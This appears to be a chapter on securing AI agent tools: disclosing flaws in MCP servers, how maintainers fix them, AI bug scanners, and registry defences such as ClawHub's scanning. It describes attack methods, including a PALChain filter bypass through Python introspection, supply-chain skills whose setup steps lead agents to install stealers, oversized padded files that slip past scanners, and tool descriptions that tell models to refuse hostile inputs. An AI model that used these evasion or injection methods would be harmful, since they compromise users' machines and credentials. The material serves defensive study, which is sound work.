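Suppose a tester has confirmed that `archive_folder`, the backup tool that puts a folder name into a shell command, will run an attacker's commands. The tester first needs a private way to reach the maintainer. Some projects describe one in a file called SECURITY.md. GitHub also has a private reporting form, but it works only if the maintainer has switched it on. Otherwise, the package's metadata or commit history may contain an email address. If the only channel is a public issue page, the tester can ask there for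 a private contact without describing the flaw.

In the long tail, a tester may not find anyone to report a flaw to, since some registry entries point to repositories that no longer exist. The tester can then ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which has experience tracing the people behind a program but can't repair the code for them.

The report should give the affected version, the steps that reproduce the effect and, if possible, a proposed fix. It should also identify who could exploit the flaw. For `archive_folder`, that could be the author of a web page the agent reads. Without this detail, a maintainer may reasonably reply that users can already run commands on their own computers.

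Finders commonly give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Shen and colleagues found that when developers acted on a flaw, the median time was 11 days, and a quarter took 50 days or more. Of the 88 flaws left alone for the first 60 days, developers eventually acted on only 26. A reminder after two weeks therefore makes sense, and a developer who has done nothing after two months will probably never act.

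Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the flaw. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately known flaws each year, or roughly 1.4% in 90 days. AI scanners have probably made that estimate too low. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. When the maintainer is absent, the delay helps users only if someone else is preparing a fix.

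When a patch arrives, the tester should repeat the original attack, try variations of it and check that ordinary requests still work. Quoting the folder name in `archive_folder`, for example, would stop the original attack but not a name that begins with a dash. An application with no maintainer won't get a patch unless the tester writes one.

The maintainer should then release the fixed version and an advisory listing the affected versions at the same time, because attackers can work out a flaw from its fix. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI models built working attacks from public fixes within hours. If the maintainer never responds, the finder has to publish alone, preferably with a workaround. VIPER-MCP's findings had received 67 CVE numbers by publication, but a flaw can get a CVE number without being fixed, so this count doesn't show how many flaws maintainers repaired.

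Finally, the fix has to reach the people who installed the application. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports Anthropic's warning that a patch in the original project may not have reached many users. A package manager can alert people who installed a package by name. If someone copies a skill from another project, no package manager tracks the copy, so they may never hear about the flaw. One update to a remote server protects every user, but only the operator can install it.

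### How often maintainers act

Shen and colleagues tracked what happened to the 221 flaws in their study of 50 agent applications. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same categories for 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers.

| Outcome | Agent applications (Shen and colleagues) | MCP servers (Shi and colleagues) |
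| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigation within 60 days | 133 (60.2%) | 33 (62.3%) |
| Later mitigation | 26 (11.8%) | 8 (15.1%) |
| Reply but no mitigation | 10 (4.5%) | 9 (17.0%) |
| No response | 52 (23.5%) | 3 (5.7%) |
| Effective mitigations | 116 of 159 (73.0%) | 37 of 41 (90.2%) |

The first study counts a disputed report as "no response", so some of those 52 developers did answer. It also counts a warning in the documentation as a "mitigation". Of the 116 effective mitigations, 12 protect only users who configure the application correctly. That leaves 104 flaws, or 47% of the original 221, that an attacker can no longer exploit under any configuration.

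These figures are weak evidence about the long tail. Shen and colleagues started with 123 applications that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and kept the 50 with the most. Servers in the long tail typically have one star or none. A maintainer with thousands of users has a reputation to protect and often colleagues to share the work, so 60.2% is probably well above the rate for one-person projects.

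The MCP study has a similar bias. Eighteen of its 53 flaws came from the issue pages of 100 popular servers, and the other 35 already had CVE entries. Both studies could count only public flaws. If someone privately reported a flaw to an abandoned project and then forgot about it, neither study would include it.

Shi and colleagues describe the response to flaws in MCP servers as slow. Repairs took 37.3 days on average, and the flaws still unrepaired when data collection ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. However, the share of flaws that had a mitigation within 60 days was almost the same as for the larger agent applications.

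Users are exposed for longer than these repair times, because a flaw exists before anyone reports it. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu measured the time from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a fixed one. For popular applications built on language models, the median was 41 days and the mean 234. The sample had only 17 patched flaws, and for five the researchers had to assume the flaw dated from the project's first release. Even so, the high mean suggests that a few flaws lasted for years.

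### Why some repairs fail

In 17 of the 43 failed mitigations in Shen and colleagues' study, developers only published a warning or moved the risky code into a package labelled experimental. In another 24, they added a filter that attackers could get around. Filters were the most common response to a flaw, with 93 cases, because a developer can often add one with a few lines of code.

PALChain shows how a filter can fail repeatedly. This module of LangChain, a library for building agents, answered logic and arithmetic questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. At first it ran whatever the model wrote, so an attacker could have it run system commands. The repairs went through three rounds:

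1. LangChain's developers made the module inspect the code first. It rejected import statements and calls to four dangerous functions, including `eval` and `system`.
2. Researchers avoided the import ban with `__import__()`, a function that loads a module without an import statement. The developers added its name to the list.
3. Researchers then used Python's ability to inspect its own objects. Starting from an empty piece of text, they followed links between Python's built-in classes until they reached a function that runs shell commands. The developers blocked eight more names, including several used in that attack.

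By then it was clear that attackers still had other ways to run code. One of the developers changed the title of the third patch because the patch couldn't be guaranteed to stop them. The team eventually moved PALChain to an experimental package, which warned users but did not fix the underlying problem.

A list of forbidden operations works only if its author has thought of every dangerous one, and Python has too many for that. A list of permitted operations is safer. Shen and colleagues point out that this would restrict an open-ended agent too much, but many small tools have only one job. A calculator could accept only numbers, brackets and a few operators, and its maintainer wouldn't need to know the ways Python can be exploited.

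Filters for web addresses can fail in the same way. Markdownify, an MCP server, has a tool that converts a web page to plain text. The tool originally checked only that the user had supplied an address, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from a private network. The patch required an ordinary web address and rejected private ones. According to Shi and colleagues, a user then pointed out that the new check came from existing code, and that every known way around that code also worked on the check.

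A flaw described in a short report can still take a lot of work to fix properly. The average repair in Shi and colleagues' study changed 203.6 lines of code across 3.3 files. A few large rewrites may account for much of that average, but 19 of the 41 repairs replaced the unsafe code with a safer design. A developer working in their spare time may add a filter instead because it takes one evening.

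These failure rates are high compared with ordinary software. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the flaw, compared with 27% of the mitigations in popular agent applications and 10% of those in MCP servers. The studies used different definitions, so the gap is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to test a patch before announcing it.

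### When the maintainer disagrees

Some reported flaws go unrepaired because the maintainer thinks the application is working as it should. A developer of Langflow, a program for building agents, gave this answer to a report that users could run Python code through one of its components. The developer argued that no sandbox could reliably contain such code because there are too many ways to escape, so administrators should not let untrusted people run it.

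The maintainers of LlamaIndex and MetaGPT, as described earlier, gave similar reasons for leaving flaws in place. Their case is strongest when the dangerous ability is the whole purpose of the tool. A patch that stops a coding agent from running code would make the agent useless. The person who installs the application also knows things its author can't, such as who will have access to it and what data it will hold.

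The argument is weaker if the application is unsafe by default or its documentation doesn't mention the danger, because administrators can't guard against a risk they don't know about. Shen and colleagues doubt that ordinary users will manage the settings well, since many put convenience first.

A finder can avoid some of these disputes by reporting the missing limit rather than the ability. For example, the finder can report that anyone who can open the login page can run code as the administrator, rather than just that the tool runs code, which is a feature. The maintainer can then fix the flaw without removing the feature. Shen and colleagues also recommend dividing broad tools into narrower ones, so that a data-analysis agent would have separate tools for fetching, processing and displaying data.

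Another compromise is to run the risky part in a container. Shen and colleagues warn that starting a new container for every session is impractical for large services. That matters less in the long tail, where a copy of an application often has one user. But a container gives little protection when the tool's job is to change the user's own files or database, because the tool needs access to the data at risk.

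### AI reports and small projects

Maintainers now also receive reports from AI scanners, and the quality of these reports has improved quickly. Lbath and colleagues write that only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were valid in 2025. In 2026, curl's maintainer described many good ones.

Lalit Maganti's *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* is a detailed account of receiving such reports. Maganti maintains trace processor, a component of Google's performance-analysis tool Perfetto. Trace processor analyses recordings that users mostly made themselves, so security specialists had rarely spent time on it. In ten weeks, a central team at Google filed 21 bugs found by AI. Seventeen were real, and Maganti's team fixed them all. The team closed the other four because the danger was hypothetical or the fix would have required a redesign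 that the risk didn't justify.

Most of the flaws were simple mistakes, such as writing past the end of a fixed-size block of memory. The reports described how an attack would work and often included a proposed fix. They peaked at several a week in early May, then slowed to one or two a week. Maganti expects them to stop eventually, because the scanner seemed to work through the code one part at a time and rarely returned to earlier parts.

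Maganti places the project in the long tail of software that gets little attention from security researchers, but it is in a much better position than most small agent applications. Maganti points out that maintaining it is a paid job, someone else runs the scanner, and a person probably removes the worst reports before they arrive.

A volunteer would find the same reports harder to handle. If each took half an hour to assess and each real flaw took another hour to fix, 21 reports would require about 28 hours. Someone with two free hours a week would spend 14 weeks on them and do nothing else on the project. A server with a thousand lines of code would probably receive far fewer reports, but many authors maintain several servers.

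Anthropic began offering open-source projects a free scanning service in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that maintainers who apply and join receive an initial scan and periodic rescans, and that no human checks the reports before they are sent. Maintainers can specify which inputs are untrusted and how to rate severity.

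In a test of an early version, professional testers examined 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, drawn from 48 projects. They judged 85 suitable for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. The test doesn't show how accurate the scanner's less serious findings are.

The service suits established projects better than the long tail. Anthropic favours projects that matter to infrastructure and user security, and says the service is for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. That restriction makes sense, since more reports wouldn't help an overloaded maintainer, but it excludes most servers maintained by one person. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, and a maintainer can pause the reports.

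An author who doesn't qualify can still have a general-purpose model review the code. Such a review cost cents per package in Ni and colleagues' npm study, so the author's time is a bigger obstacle than the price. An author who has abandoned the project won't run a review.

### Whether repair keeps pace with discovery

Discovery has grown much faster than repair. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The increase has several possible causes, and few records include the tool used to find the flaw.

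Repair times have hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, reports them to software makers, and publishes the dates of its reports. Among flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. But these medians leave out the flaws that nobody fixed, which are the main concern for small projects.

The share of reports that lead to a fix varies greatly with how they reach the maintainer:

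| Programme | How it reports | Reports | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent | Selected reports | 87 | 82 (94%) |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports | 62 | 36 (58%) |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 (24%) |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 (25%) |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 (5%) |

The programmes reported to different projects at different times, so the table can't prove that careful selection causes more repairs. Many of the bulk reports may also be too recent for a fix. Syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel that predates these AI systems, also had a low repair rate. It reported 8,387 bugs between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed 26% of them within 90 days.

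Anthropic's earlier figures suggest that well-known projects have more trouble fixing flaws than acknowledging reports. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of 1,596 reports by 22 May, but only 97 fixes had landed. The two Anthropic rows in the table add up to 5,087 reports and 629 fixes by November. The share of reports with a fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

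Some of those flaws may have been fixed without Anthropic noticing. SecurityWeek reported that the company said it was probably undercounting fixes because some projects repair flaws without an advisory. The company also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Duplicate reports also waste some of the maintainers' time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell in November partly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate other Anthropic findings.

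A team auditing the long tail should limit its reports to what maintainers can handle. Lbath and colleagues advise finders to send only flaws they have confirmed, each with a proposed fix. If ten servers by one author share the same mistake, one report with a reusable patch is better than ten separate reports.

### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the fix. Maganti gives well-written reports to a coding agent, which produces a change of 10 to 20 lines in about ten minutes. Maganti then reads every line. This works for mechanical mistakes, but one report exposed a deeper problem, in which part of the program could outlive the data it relied on. A small patch would have stopped the crash but made the code harder to understand, so Maganti's team redesigned that part instead.

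Larger programmes have had encouraging results. Lbath and colleagues report that Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and that maintainers accepted 69% of another programme's patches. At OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for its partners, developers later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes.

A low withdrawal rate doesn't prove that the fixes work. Developers withdraw a patch when it breaks something, but they may not notice when a patch leaves another way to attack. PALChain's first filter would have passed a test that repeated only the original attack. AI review can catch some of these mistakes, but on one benchmark a model's verdict on a fix matched a careful human reading in only 85% of cases.

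An AI-written patch also needs someone with permission to release it. If the maintainer has left, a correct patch can sit in the project's queue indefinitely while users continue to install the vulnerable version. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, with flaws in widely used projects as one priority, but credits for AI use don't give anyone permission to release a patch.

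### When nobody answers

If the deadline passes without a reply, the finder still has several options:

| Option | Who can do it | Whom it helps | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public advisory | The finder or a coordinator | People who check advisories | It also informs attackers |
| Fork | Anyone, if the licence allows it | Users who switch to the new copy | Someone has to maintain it |
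| Removal | The registry | New users | Existing copies remain |
| Direct warning | A registry, host or employer | Existing users | It needs a way to reach them |

A public advisory is usually the minimum, because users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. It should explain how to avoid the danger, for example by disabling one tool, and include a tested patch if there is one. The finder can leave out a working exploit, although a capable attacker could still reconstruct one.

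Few users of small applications are likely to see an advisory, and advisories can be hard to find by searching. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports that a search of the CVE list for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" returned 119 records, of which only 24 were confirmed flaws in MCP software. Most of the others concerned unrelated things abbreviated MCP, such as computer chips and Linux drivers. An advisory should therefore give the exact package name and versions, so that software can match it against what people have installed.

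A fork makes sense when people depend on the application and someone is willing to maintain the copy. Otherwise there will be two abandoned projects instead of one. Users also can't easily tell an honest fork from a malicious one, so the fork's author should keep the changes small and publish them.

Removing an application from the registry prevents new installations, which may be enough if few people use it. Removal is harder to justify if the flaw affects only one optional feature, because users who need the application may get it from a less trustworthy source instead. A direct warning is the best option for existing users, but usually only a host or an employer knows who they are.

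For most abandoned servers, the finder should publish an advisory with a patch and ask the registry to flag the entry. A fork is worth the effort only for the few servers with active users. If the flaw is in a remote server that strangers can attack, the finder can also contact the hosting company, which may be able to reach the owner or disconnect the server.

### Putting warnings in tool descriptions

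When nobody will repair a server, a host or an employer may still be able to change the information the model gets about it. Tool descriptions guide the model's choices, but Shi and colleagues found that only 7% of 1,856 descriptions from 100 MCP servers included any security guidance.

Their system, SpellSmith, tries to prevent attacks without changing the server's code:

1. It reads a tool's name, description and inputs and estimates what could go wrong.
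2. It rewrites the description to name the dangerous ability, the inputs an attacker might control, the likely type of flaw and the requests the model should refuse.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to reconsider whether the tool and its arguments fit the user's request.

The new description of `archive_folder` might include a warning that the folder name is passed to a shell and an instruction for the model to refuse any name containing a semicolon.

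Shi and colleagues tested SpellSmith with 792 malicious requests based on the flaws in their study. The table shows how many succeeded at least once, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool description | Without the second check | With the second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 506 (63.9%) | 25 (3.2%) |
| General warning | 225 (28.4%) | 12 (1.5%) |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 101 (12.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
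| SpellSmith's warning | 72 (9.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

The second check worked better than any of the new descriptions, cutting successful attacks from 506 to 25 with the description unchanged. A warning about the wrong type of flaw worked almost as well as a warning about the right type, so much of the benefit may come from making the model generally cautious.

The published results don't show how often a suspicious model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this test. An employer considering the method should first try it on a few hundred ordinary tasks. The experiment also used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

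The flaw remains in the server's code, so anyone who can connect to the server without going through the protected model can still exploit it. This makes the method unsuitable for an exposed remote server. It is more useful as a temporary measure for a local server that staff can't yet replace.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) requires developers who supply software commercially on the EU market to handle flaws in it. A hobbyist who publishes a free, open-source MCP server without seeking a profit has no duties under the Act, even if they accept donations or host the code on GitHub or npm.

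The Act treats anyone who sells an agent application as a manufacturer, even someone working alone. The same can apply to a company that gives an application away to earn money from a related service. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities of any flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

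Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then provide a contact for reporting flaws, follow a coordinated disclosure policy and supply free security updates. They must normally do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties.

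The Act may help unpaid authors most by requiring manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component of their product to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix they have developed. A hobbyist whose server ends up inside a paid product could therefore receive a ready-made patch. The Act can't make the hobbyist merge it, and it does nothing for a server that no company uses.

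## Checks at the registry: admission, rescanning and removal

A registry controls what its users find and download, so it can stop new installations for all of them, including those who never hear about a patch or an advisory. VirusTotal (2026) notes that most OpenClaw users find and install skills through ClawHub. A change to ClawHub's rules can therefore affect tens of thousands of skills.

The official MCP registry, by contrast, holds no code; its entries point to packages on npm and similar sites, or to remote servers. When the Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched the registry, it planned for marketplaces and companies' private catalogues to copy these entries. An entry that the maintainers mark as deleted can therefore disappear from many catalogues, if the catalogues' operators act on the mark.

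### Four ways to admit an application

| Model | Before users can install | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open publication | The registry checks little more than the author's account | Users are the first to encounter new malware |
| Automatic scan | Software examines each release, though some registries list it first | Anything the scanner misses gets in |
| Human review | A person examines each submission | It takes many hours, and later changes need another review |
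| Curated build | The operator picks applications, builds them from source and signs the result | It covers few applications |

OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT plugins using both human reviewers and automated checks. The reviewers had a fixed list of operations to examine, but a plugin's author could change what an approved operation did without resubmitting the plugin, because the code ran on the author's own server. A skill is harder to review because it has no such list, and its instructions can lead an agent to use any tool the agent has.

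The official MCP registry is nearly open to anyone, but authors must pass an identity check by proving that they control a GitHub account or web domain, which becomes part of the server's name. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, the registry leaves code scanning to the package registries that host the code and the marketplaces that copy the entries.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work. They keep servers with security vulnerabilities and warn users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* ban uploading malware, even for research, so a tester can't legitimately publish a harmful server to see whether anyone notices.

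ClawHub also accepts reports of malicious skills but sends people who find an unintended flaw in a skill's code to the publisher. An abandoned application with a confirmed flaw can therefore stay listed on either registry. Someone who wants such a server removed may have more success with a downstream marketplace, since each one can set its own policy.

Curated catalogues set stricter conditions. Stacklok's *Registry criteria* outlines a scoring system for MCP servers that combines regular automated checks with manual review of documentation and similar matters. It separates "Verified" servers from community ones and accepts only certain open-source licences. It can also require a minimum number of GitHub stars and maintainers. Much of the long tail would fail the star requirement, since a typical server has one star or none.

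Anthropic's policy for its software directory also covers how applications behave. An application may collect only the data it needs and may not keep extra conversation data, even in logs. Anthropic can hold developers to this rule, but compliance is hard to check when the software runs on the developer's own server.

### The ClawHub campaign

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could upload a skill to ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's documentation from February 2026, the age requirement was meant to slow abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. An attacker could satisfy it by creating accounts and waiting a week.

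That month, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc* attributes 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which used the fake-prerequisite trick. On Windows, the fake prerequisite was a program in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, it was a command for the user to paste into Terminal. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.

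The campaign reused a few disguises many times. It included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube helpers and a set of skills with names like "clawhubb", which would catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own program. The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two were working tools for a betting market in which one line, among hundreds, gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

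By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the registry grew even faster.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a way for users to report skills. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub automatically hid any skill that more than three people had reported. This needed little staff time, but a malicious skill stayed visible until several users had noticed and reported it. Four hostile accounts could also have hidden a competitor's skill until a moderator restored it.

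ClawHub then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal. OpenClaw's announcement sets out the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files together with a record of its publisher and versions, then computes a hash of the whole package.
2. If VirusTotal already has an AI verdict for that hash, ClawHub uses it.
3. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the package. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads it and reports what the skill does.
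4. ClawHub approves a benign skill, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

Because the package includes the publisher's details, an identical skill from a new account gets a different hash and needs a new analysis. The daily scans help when VirusTotal starts detecting a threat it previously missed. They are less useful if the attacker leaves the skill unchanged but alters a file the skill downloads.

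The scan ran after publication, so there could be a gap between publication and the verdict. OpenClaw also warned that a carefully written prompt injection could pass the scan, and that a clean result did not mean a skill was safe.

### What got past the scans

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five that the registry had not blocked.

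Two of the skills, published on 17 May, included instructions for users to install a fake prerequisite. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, three months after Koi had described the same trick in more than 300 skills. The attacker had changed the server and the malware but kept the wording pattern, so a fairly simple text rule might have caught both.

One file in a third skill, omnicogg, began with a malicious command followed by 22 MB of filler. Many scanners skip files that large, and VirusTotal rated the skill clean. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed it publicly in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. A registry needs someone to follow published research as well as its own alerts.

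The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice and fetched a list of about 60 products from a website before answering any question. It recommended these products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations without releasing a new version. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price.

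OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined, so readers can't estimate from its five finds how many malicious skills remained. The 627 malicious skills that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed in ClawHub's April snapshot give a better idea of the scale, though ClawHub may already have blocked some of them.

Scanning also did not protect the rankings that lead users to a skill. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let the company push its own test skill to first place in a category. Agents ran the skill 3,900 times in six days. ClawHub fixed the flaw after Silverfort reported it in March 2026.

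### ClawHub's current rules

According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now keeps a new release out of search and blocks its installation until it passes the security checks. If the checks time out or fail repeatedly, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. This rule could stop an oversized file like omnicogg's, as long as the scanner treats a skipped file as a failure.

The scanners have changed too. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* no longer lists VirusTotal. It now lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner and OpenClaw's own ClawScan, which combines all the evidence into a verdict. Because A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, ClawHub will reject any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. A few honest authors may have to repackage their skills, but attackers can't use those files to hide code from the scanner.

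Each release receives a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. For example, a skill that posts from the user's account might get a Review status and a Medium risk level, which would not imply that its author is dishonest.

OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is also available as a free program that runs several skill scanners and sends their results to a model for judgement. Authors can use it to fix problems before they submit a skill, but attackers can also use it to rewrite a skill until it passes. The registry therefore still needs checks that outsiders can't test their skills against in advance, such as a person reading a random sample.

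ClawHub can act against publishers as well as skills. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub checks daily for signs of abuse and automatically sends a warning with a deadline when an account reaches a threshold. If the account is still over the threshold after the deadline, ClawHub may restrict it without human involvement. If the scanners block a release, its author can download the results, correct the skill and submit a new version. A banned author can appeal through a form.

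### Why one approval is not enough

An author can get approval for a harmless version and add harmful code later. The npm package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi found that the package's first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

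ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and puts total downloads at just over 1,643. Koi published its findings eight days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its weekly downloads were in active use. The true number could be quite different, since one user may download a package many times.

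A full review of version 1.0.0 would have found nothing wrong, but a reviewer comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have had one new line to read, containing an unfamiliar email address. Checking the changes in each update is therefore quicker and more informative than repeating the original review, although a patient attacker could spread the harmful code over several updates.

The July 2026 campaign that reached 1.7 million installations used the same approach with skills. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, on 2 July the attacker copied the entire code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. Three days later, unchanged copies of Paperclip's skills appeared on Skills.sh, a marketplace run by Vercel, and began to collect installations.

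The attacker added the malicious instructions on 11 July, and the skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list the same day. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. The command downloaded and ran a program that searched for passwords and access keys in more than 100 places.

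Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. The malicious version had been available for 22 days. The 1.7 million figure is the sum of the installation counters for several related skills and includes repeat installations, so it is not the number of victims. An agent that never opened the setup guide might not have run the malware.

The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Outside researchers and an automated scanning service spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one, but PyPI still recorded downloads of both until 26 July.

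The Paperclip copies were probably not an isolated case. A press release from Zenity (2026), which sells agent security products, reports dozens of other malicious skills. One went undetected for several months and reached more than 250,000 installations.

### What pins, hashes, signatures and names prove

Registries and users have four common ways to control which code they receive and from whom. A version pin makes the installer use one version and ignore later ones. A content hash identifies the exact files. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An identity check ties a publisher to an account or domain.

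| Check | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version pin | The user requested a particular version | The version is safe, or its files have stayed the same |
| Content hash | The files are identical to the ones someone examined | The examination was correct, or the files won't download something harmful |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed these exact files | The signer is honest, or nobody has stolen the key |
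| Publisher identity | The publisher controls a certain account or domain | The publisher is trustworthy, or belongs to the organisation the name suggests |

A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have avoided the harmful line. The same pin would block security fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin. For a skill installed straight from a GitHub project, pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a version number, because the author may be able to change the files without changing the number.

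A pin or hash would not have helped with money-radar, because the skill fetched its harmful content from a website each time it ran. Pins and hashes also cannot keep a remote server's behaviour from changing, because its operator can replace the code without sending the user anything. A hash of the server's tool list would reveal a new or reworded tool but not a change in what an existing tool does.

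A signature provides more assurance when the catalogue's operator builds the package from source. One of the attacker's PyPI packages was supposedly an ordinary command-line program for Paperclip. Its public source code looked harmless, but the published package contained different files that the attacker had uploaded by hand. The attacker's signature on that package would have been valid. A catalogue that built the program from the public source would have produced the harmless version instead. Building from source would not have helped with the one-line change in postmark-mcp if the source already contained it.

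Identity checks work best against direct impersonation. Postmark states that it had never published an official MCP server on npm, so a check against the company's domain would have shown that postmark-mcp came from someone else. The package's author would still have passed a check for being a real person, since Koi describes a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had many legitimate projects.

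Similar names are harder to deal with. The Paperclip attacker registered the domain getpaperclipp.com, with an extra "p", and could have passed a check that they owned it. According to OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub*, only the owner of the name "openclaw" can publish a package beginning with @openclaw. This rule protects the exact name, but users or moderators still have to notice similar ones.

The checks can also have bugs. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure functionality In github.com/modelcontextprotocol/registry* describes a low-severity flaw in the official registry's test of who owns a container image, a common form of packaged software. If the site hosting the image was too busy to respond, the registry skipped the test, so a publisher could list someone else's image under their own name.

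### What removal can do

A registry should keep a record of what it removes. When the official MCP registry removes a server, its maintainers normally change the status to "deleted" and keep the entry readable, so that marketplaces know what to drop. By contrast, postmark-mcp's developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. This removed the public copy, but the installed copies kept forwarding email.

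Marketplaces that copy entries also need to check for deletions. The official registry suggests collecting updates about once an hour. A marketplace that did so only once a week could keep offering malware for days after the registry removed it.

People who already have the application need a way to find out if it is malicious. Koi responded to the ClawHub campaign with Clawdex, a skill that compares a user's installed skills with a list of known malicious ones. A registry could publish such a list itself, with the hash of every version it removes for malice. The hashes would also identify exact copies that people had renamed or taken from another site, but only if the registry hashed the skill's files without the publisher's details.

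### Strict admission or open publication

The maintainers of the official MCP registry prefer openness. They have little capacity for moderation and want each marketplace to set its own standards. An author with no reputation can publish immediately, and no single organisation decides which tools people may use. A company with that power and its own agent products could use security rules to keep out competitors, or neglect categories of tools it doesn't understand.

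Open publication has a serious weakness when every organisation relies on another to do the checking. The official registry relies partly on npm to detect malicious code. An outside company found the harmful version of postmark-mcp, and the author took it down.

Koi argues that manual review can't keep up once a registry has more than 2,000 skills. ClawHub's growth supports this. Between March and June 2026, it gained about 350 skills a day, net of removals. Reading each new skill for half an hour would have required about 32 full-time reviewers, not counting the time needed to review updates.

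Automatic blocking needs fewer people but turns away more honest authors. In the audit of ClawHub's scanners, the language-model scanner flagged about 19% of the skills that raised no concern. An author with little free time may abandon a project rather than appeal. Delays can also harm users directly, because a fix for a careless flaw waits in the same queue as everything else.

Strict rules may also push authors elsewhere, since they can share skills without a registry. In mid-2026, public GitHub projects held about 29 times as many distinct skill files as ClawHub had listings. A registry that rejected half its submissions might make its own users safer but send other users to places with no checks. The low uptake of ChatGPT plugins is only weak evidence for this effect, because review was not their only drawback.

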